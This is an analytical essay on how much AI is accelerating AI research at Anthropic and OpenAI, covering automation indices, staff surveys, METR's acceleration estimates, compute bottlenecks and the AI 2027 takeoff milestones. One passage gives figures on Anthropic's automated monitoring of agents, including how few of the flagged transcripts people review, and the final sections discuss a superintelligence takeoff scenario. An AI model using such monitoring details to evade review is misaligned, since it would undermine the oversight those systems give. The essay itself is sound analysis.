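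A newer trial avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight working hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures how much a better model helps rather than the total speedup from AI.

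## Records from AI companies of how much work people still do

Experiments like these each cover one problem and last hours or days. AI companies can track all the work their researchers do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures, mostly in 2026, on how much of that work AI does.

### Anthropic's inventory of research tasks

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which appeared in September 2026, includes an index of how far Claude has automated the company's own AI research. Anthropic started from about 15,000 tasks that it sampled from its work logs, Slack messages and documents of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of which are the most specific. The index weights these 378 by staff time and rates each on Epoch AI's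 scale of automation:

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | People do everything |
| 1 and 2 | AI assists | People do the work with some help from AI |
| 3 | AI collaborates | People and AI share the work |
| 4 | AI leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and people supervise |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | AI does the task without any human involvement |

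In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so between 64% and 74% must have been at exactly level 3. None of the measured work was at level 5.

When Claude leads a task, a person still requests it and supervises the result. How much direction-setting people still do depends on the task. If Claude leads the debugging of a training run, people have still decided what to train. If it leads the choice of the next experiment, it has taken over part of the direction-setting. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the second case as the main reason to watch the move from "collaborates" to "leads". The 26% total doesn't separate the two cases.

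The ratings also don't translate directly into a human-only share. Suppose people still spend 10% of the original time on the 26% of work that Claude leads, 50% on the 66% where it collaborates, and all of it on the remaining 8%. Human time has then fallen to about 44% of what it was. If people need only 5% and 25% of the original time for the first two categories, it has fallen to about 26%. In both cases, most of the remaining human time goes to work where Claude collaborates, so the result depends more on how much Claude helps with that work than on the share it leads.

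These calculations assume that the weights are shares of the time the work took before AI, as Amdahl's formula requires. But Anthropic sampled the tasks in July 2026, when Claude was already writing most of the code. If the weights date from the same period, tasks that now take people little time get little weight, and the index understates how much of the original work Claude has taken over.

The change since February looks fast. If work that Claude leads took no human time, the human share would have fallen from over 99% to 74% in six months, or about 44% a year. By Tadepalli's estimates, that would be enough to keep progress accelerating at σ = 0.61, but not at σ = 0, where the share must fall by 58% a year. The comparison is rough because it uses only two dates, leaves out the time people spend supervising, and comes from a company whose stock of chips was growing. A scale with few levels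 can also exaggerate sudden changes, because if Claude improved a little at many tasks that were already close to level 4, a large share of the work could reach level 4 within months while human time fell only slightly.

One Claude model studied how staff do each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A judge from the same family might overrate Claude's contribution. Written records add to this risk because they contain nearly everything an agent does but little of what a researcher thinks between sessions. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, outside verification would require companies to share a method, and third parties or another company's models to check the judge.

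### Who writes the code

The records of code go back further. Before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and because the remainder includes code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

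The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that by October, the company's engineers were making five times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as six months earlier.

Engineers probably did not become five times as useful in six months. Agents write more lines than a task needs, and they also write code that nobody would have paid a person to write. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey in which 27% of the work staff did with Claude was of this second kind, including documentation, extra tests and small convenience tools. Some of it is valuable, but much of it is probably worth less than the work engineers would have chosen when code took more effort to write.

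The gap between growth in code output and growth in productivity seems to have widened. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, they merged 67% more sets of changes per day, and in the 2025 survey staff estimated their productivity gain at 50%. In 2026, researchers estimated a fourfold gain while engineers were merging eight times as much code. The figures use different measures of code and come from partly different groups of people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

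The share of code that Claude writes is also a poor guide to how much coding people still do. If each engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People probably don't write more code by hand than before, so either Claude's share is higher than 80% or other software generated some of the rest. One employee told colleagues that they had last written code about five months earlier. A further rise in Claude's share would save such people no time, because they already write no code themselves.

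### What staff estimate

In the August 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. They usually kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

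The fourfold estimate comes from the March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The company asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The last condition was meant to exclude work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. If the estimate were accurate and the mix of tasks stayed the same, tasks that AI doesn't speed up could have taken at most a quarter of a researcher's original working time.

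Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat smaller. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the exact question or about the biases in their answers, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. People who have relied on AI for months also have little recent experience working without it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

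The fourfold estimate also describes individual output, not the company's progress. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### From writing to reviewing to paying attention

When engineers at Anthropic wrote their own code, colleagues could usually review it about as fast as they wrote it. Once Claude wrote most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic then automated part of the review. Claude's reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, so they cannot replace human reviewers entirely.

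Better code also takes less work to review. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equally good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. The remaining 24% of sessions include failures, unclear outcomes and cases in which a person had to step in.

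By the autumn, the shortage had moved from reviewers' time to people's attention in general. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August, counting only agents that people use interactively. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March. But agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

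By Amdahl's formula, the average session would still take 80% as long if agents worked instantly, a speedup of only 1.25 times, whereas it would run five times as fast if people responded instantly. These figures describe how long sessions last, not how much human work they involve, since an agent may wait two hours for an answer that takes a person two minutes. Employees can also start more sessions than they can follow, which lengthens the average wait without slowing the important sessions.

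Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an engineer or researcher reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output. In 40 hours, they would get through about 9% of it. Much of the output consists of intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, but people have to decide which parts to skip, and the agents give them little help with this. One engineer complained that agents ask for attention with the same urgency whether a problem is trivial or serious.

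Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. For example, some use one agent to sort the requests of others, or have one agent review another's output. Meta-work has risen from 10% to 22% of staff's interactive Claude sessions, and its share is highest among infrastructure teams, at 29%. Technical staff who don't manage anyone also spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, probably because people spend more of their day on coordination and decisions. So some of the time that AI saves on coding goes to new human work.

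Anthropic has almost completely automated the checking of its agents for dangerous behaviour. Its monitoring systems screen agents' actions before they happen, and in August they blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These systems don't check whether an experiment's conclusion is right, so they remove little of the work of judging results.

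Anthropic's hiring suggests which work it expects to stay human. Junior hires fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Hochstein infers that agents can do the well-defined tasks that junior engineers used to get, but cannot yet replace the judgement of senior ones. Hiring is in one respect better evidence than a survey answer, because Anthropic is spending money on its belief, but it still shows only what the company believes about the next few years.

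### Comparable figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's records show a similar change over the same months. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organization made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median user used more than $600 worth of them a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did.

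This ratio is about half of Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI's covers its research organization, while Anthropic's covers the whole company but counts only interactive agents. Neither ratio shows how many researchers it would take to do the agents' work. An agent can write in an hour what would take a person a week, or spend the hour on an approach an experienced researcher would have rejected immediately.

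OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories of research work. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small share is only weak evidence that people still set direction, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

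The record of interventions is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks, which it grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's 76% success rate excludes sessions that needed corrections, so the two companies' success rates can't be compared. OpenAI's count also doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of redesign.

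Some human work has disappeared. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions to concentrate on improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. In these cases AI saves time for both the researcher, who gets an answer sooner, and the colleague who would have given it.

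Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Their supply of chips also grew a lot, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because a failure at any step of the research process can hold up the rest.

### Activity and progress

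All these records track who does the work. To find out whether the human part limits progress, a company would have to measure how its results change when people have more or less time for that part. The figure of 80% waiting time comes closest to showing this, but Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If most of the waiting agents have minor tasks, faster human responses would add output but hardly any progress.

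Overall activity can stay high while important work slows down, as happened at OpenAI. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, the company's new and most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use stayed almost the same.

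The companies also report on themselves, and they choose what to publish. Evidence of rapid automation helps Anthropic sell Claude and supports its chief executive's call for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with data access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Even when a company shows outside evaluators its confidential evidence, the public may still be unable to check their results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw such evidence and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways,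 and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

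## Measured speedup of a whole AI company

Amdahl's ceiling limits how fast research as a whole can advance. Measuring that speed requires tracking how quickly the research produces better AI models. Counts of code, agent hours or completed tasks don't measure it. METR tracked this at Anthropic for the assessment it published on November 5, 2026, and later that month OpenAI released a record of how well each generation of its models predicts text.

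### What METR could examine

Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training chips, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

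The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each of these by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It also makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone looking only at released models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

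Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR also acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. The main evidence outsiders can examine is an index of model capability.

### Nearly two years of progress in one

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the pattern of scores, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's original index scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at about 158.6, a pace of roughly 15 points a year.

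In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. The starting period matters too, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

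When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with other developers' models could hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

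Part of the rise could also be a one-off gain. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the speed of research. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of online comments, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. METR argues against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but a jump followed by faster growth is harder to rule out. If that is what happened, the speed of research rose by less than the main estimate implies.

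Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also relied on the redacted evidence, so the weaknesses of the index alone do not show that their estimate is wrong.

The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. An earlier acceleration came with the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI found no sign of it on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming problems on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been training their models for such conditions. Research that lacks clear goals and quick feedback may likewise have benefited less from the recent acceleration.

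### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can speed up without help from AI by hiring more people, buying more chips or finding a better method. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this figure substantially uncertain.

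The interviews suggest that AI helps researchers try more ideas. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

Another possible explanation, which gives AI assistance much less credit, is that Anthropic made the same improvement in reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Few people credit coding agents with that change, because agents were still poor. The rate at which Anthropic's scores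 were rising also roughly doubled, about a year later.

This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well METR answers the objection.

METR's figure of 2 also compares two periods, while the overall speedup in Amdahl's formula compares research with AI to the same research without it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because AI was already helping researchers to some extent before October 2025.

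Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Research close to the limit set by human tasks would gain little from better AI, so METR's conclusion would be informative about that limit if its reasoning were public. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's review

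Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but "not yet" twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

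The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

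In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Both organizations put the speedup of research in the summer of 2026 near 2, and neither can measure it precisely enough to tell whether it was above or below 2.

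### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's record tracks pretraining loss, a narrower measure than a capability index. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

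In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

This does not mean that research at OpenAI became seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how much this can matter with the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

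OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's similar index, MCI, show no matching break. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in the loss trend can't be converted into an overall speedup.

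The record also doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI. Loss falls when a company trains on more chips, chooses better data or improves its algorithms, whether people or AI systems found the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that doesn't rely on AI systems doing research. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use chips it had been unable to use well.

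The timing supports this explanation for at least the first part of the drop. The trend changed in February, but OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers until June, and the research behind a model comes months before its release. AI could have contributed more to the models that came out in the autumn. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also writes that a burst of AI-assisted advances in training algorithms could begin in 2027, which suggests he doesn't think one caused the 2026 drop.

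### How much of the work was not sped up

If researchers' tasks go much faster than the company's research as a whole, some part of the process must be holding the rest back. Amdahl's formula gives the size of that part. Solving it for f, the share of the original time that did not speed up, gives:

**f = (s/S − 1) / (s − 1)**

Here s is the task speedup and S is the overall speedup. If tasks are 4 times faster and overall progress is 2 times faster, the share of work that stayed slow is f = (4/2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third. If tasks are 12 times faster and the overall speedup is the same, f is 5/11, or about 45%. The share is larger because a twelvefold task speedup would have more than doubled the pace of progress if only a third of the work had stayed slow.

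The overall speedup affects the answer even more. This table uses METR's central figure and the two values that would not have surprised it:

| Task speedup | Progress 1.3× faster | 2× faster | 3× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 69% | 33% | 11% |
| 12× | 75% | 45% | 27% |

The task speedups of 4 and 12 are both estimates by Anthropic's staff. The fourfold estimate comes from the March poll of its research teams. The twelvefold estimate comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji on how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work. Brinsa reports that their average answer in October was about 12. METR considered this very loose evidence.

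Taken literally, a share of 45% would limit the speedup to 2.2 times. Anthropic would already have almost all the speedup it could ever get from AI, unless the share shrank. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Why this share is not the human-only share

The formula uses the speedup of the tasks that AI affects, but the staff estimates seem to cover whole jobs, including the parts that only people can do. If a researcher's whole job goes 12 times faster, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up took at most one twelfth of the original time, or about 8%. If both the 12 and the 2 are right, most of the delay must come from something other than the researchers' own work.

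The 12 may well be wrong, though. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a speedup of 4 would mean that Anthropic values its AI tools as highly as having every technical employee think, write, code and attend meetings four times as fast without AI. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. Employees voting with emoji in October probably didn't have such a strict comparison in mind.

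They may have been thinking of the tasks they do now, many of which they would never have done without AI. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work. A comment on Redwood Research's post makes the related criticism that measures of how much faster people work don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If an engineer builds ten small tools in the time one used to take, but only two are useful, the engineer is building tools ten times as fast while the company's research gains much less.

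Even useful extra work brings diminishing returns. One commenter on Kwa's estimates wrote that AI let them test more product ideas for less money, but that they found good ones about as often as before. If progress rose with the square root of research output, for example, 12 times as much research would advance a field only about 3.5 times as fast, even if AI did all of it.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to the speedup in researchers' work that would be needed to produce it. The calculation has three steps:

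- **From capability to algorithms.** Capability grows because companies train on more chips and because they find better algorithms. If the growth in training chips stays the same, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, and then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
- **From algorithms to labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips does not respond, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
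- **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months, the necessary speedup may be about 10 times.

The factor of 2.5 to 3 in the first step follows if better algorithms supply between half and two thirds of normal progress. If they supply half, normal progress of 1 consists of 0.5 from algorithms and 0.5 from training chips. To reach 2 with the chip part unchanged, the algorithm part has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a factor of 3.

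Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup agrees surprisingly well with the staff's 12. The agreement is weak support for the 12, because other reasonable assumptions would give quite different results. But the calculation shows that the gap between 12 and 2 can arise without any human-only share. Amdahl's formula would attribute the gap to 45% of the work not speeding up, whereas in Cotra's calculation every part of a researcher's job speeds up, but progress speeds up less because it also depends on other things.

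The numbers also come from different dates. The 4 is from March, when staff were using less capable models than in October. The 12 and the 2 are both from October, but the models staff could use in October came from research done months earlier, when AI helped less. Some of the effect of October's faster work will appear only in later models. In the formula, that delay counts as work that did not speed up.

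### Chips as a rival explanation

Experiments have to wait for chips no matter how little human work remains, so a shortage of chips can produce the same gap between task speedups and overall progress as a shortage of human judgement.

METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. Companies use training compute to train the models they intend to use or sell, and research compute to run experiments on how to build them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute in step with AI's help to researchers, since testing ideas becomes more valuable when ideas and code are easy to produce.

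Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

**(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

If AI makes labour three times as productive and the company also triples its research compute, software progress becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast, with 55% of the acceleration coming from labour and 45% from compute. Without the extra compute, labour would have to become about 7.4 times as productive for the same speedup. Researchers could therefore be getting much less help from AI than Cotra's calculation suggests, with extra compute accounting for the rest of the speedup.

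Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration leaves 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for research compute. The split matters for the future because a company that can't get more chips would lose the part of the speedup that comes from compute. That would be true even if AI indirectly caused the whole 80%, which one can argue on the grounds that Anthropic wouldn't have needed the extra chips if AI hadn't produced so many experiments to run.

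The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic about the same as the last one. That is probably false, because the company has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have expanded research compute less, and AI's direct help would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark reports Tadepalli's estimate that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. Anthropic has not published how much its research compute grew, so outsiders can't check which case is closer to the truth.

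METR saw no significant bottleneck in the supply of chips for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this but thinks it is because Anthropic can keep adding chips. On that view, chips would hold the company back if their number stopped growing, as it does in models of a software intelligence explosion.

How much a fixed stock of chips would slow research depends on whether labour can replace them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity, 2.58 and about zero, have very different implications for the gap between 12 and 2. Suppose that labour and chips start out equally important, that the number of chips stays the same and that researchers' labour really does become 12 times as productive:

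| Elasticity between labour and chips | Speedup of research from 12× labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.3× |
| 1, as in Cotra's and Tadepalli's models | 3.5× |
| 0 | 1× (no speedup) |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 2.58, researchers can mostly work around a chip shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Chips would then explain only part of the gap, and the rest would have to come from inflated staff estimates, low-value work, diminishing returns or tasks that still wait for people. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour is useful only with extra chips, so a chip shortage alone could hold back progress even if the human-only share were tiny. Whitfill and Wu's data don't show which elasticity is right, so the same overall speedup is compatible with a large human-only share or almost none.

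Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that both people and chips are scarce. One researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", Barlark reports. More chips would relieve only the compute bottleneck. The researcher who thought hiring contributed most to the speedup also gave a reason to doubt that chips are the whole explanation, because new colleagues would add little if every experiment were already waiting for a free machine. A company could test this by giving some teams more chips and others more people, and comparing how much each group's results improved.

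## What forecasters and critics conclude about the human limit

No published experiment separates the effects of a shortage of people from those of a shortage of chips, so forecasters still rely on judgement about how much the remaining human work will slow AI research. Much of their argument goes back to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and the best humans at every mental task by December.

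### The milestones of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind those nine months. They first guessed how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra chips. They then guessed how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Overall speedup | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
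|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research | 5× | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250× | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, vastly better than the best person | 2,000× | – |

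At each of the first three milestones, the AI must also finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best people, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The speedups shorten more than a century of human work to about a year. For example, 19 years of work would take about three months at a speedup of 79, the geometric mean of 25 and 250. All these figures are rough guesses, and the 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

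In estimating the first speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's formula, an overall speedup of 5 from a task speedup of 100 means that tasks that took about 19% of the original time did not speed up.

The later speedups leave much less room for slow tasks. Under Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 250 is possible only if at most 0.4% of the original work keeps its old pace, which is less than ten minutes of a 40-hour week. For a speedup of 2,000, the maximum is 72 seconds a week.

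### The charge and the reply

Steve Newman made this objection later that month in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. He pointed out that besides designing and running experiments, AI companies clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. They may also need experts in law or business to judge a model's work in those fields. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Newman called a projected 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection", because even a small activity that stayed slow would prevent it.

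The forecast already addressed part of this. If researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI cannot speed up that half, Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But an AI that chose experiments much better than people do could exceed that limit, because research would need fewer experiments. If a fifth as many experiments brought the same progress and choosing them took no time, the work would go 10 times as fast.

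That arithmetic is correct, but it concerns an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments and poor at carrying them out. Today's models are roughly the opposite, as Newman expected. He thought skill at choosing experiments would develop well after skill at implementing them. He also doubted that progress is simply the product of two factors, where a gain in one can always make up for a lack of progress in the other.

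The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied more directly, and Newman quotes him in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Greenblatt argued that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform all human researchers even at the task that would otherwise hold the work back. He expected such a system to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman had assumed that the milestone covered only the work of someone with the job title "AI researcher". He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone, but said that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

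### Does the definition answer the objection?

Under Greenblatt's reading, the human-only share is zero once a superhuman AI researcher exists, so human work can no longer limit the speed of research. The AI must also be 30 times as fast as people, so even tasks at which it is no better than the best person would go fast enough for an overall speedup of 25 if nothing else causes delay. For a speedup of 250 or 2,000, the AI would have to make the same progress with far less work or make very good use of its many copies.

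But defining a milestone to include the slowest task to automate doesn't make that task easier to automate, and AI can't reach the milestone until it can do that task. Until then, people still do some of the research, and Amdahl's law still applies. The human limit therefore matters most in the period between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the speedup gradually from 5 to 25 over this period, so that four years of human work take about four months. If one essential human task kept the speedup at 5 until the end, the same work would take almost ten months. At that speedup, a last skill that needed 15 years of human work, near the top of their range for the harder cases, would take three years. The objection is therefore a reason to expect full automation to arrive later and more gradually, but not to expect a permanent limit.

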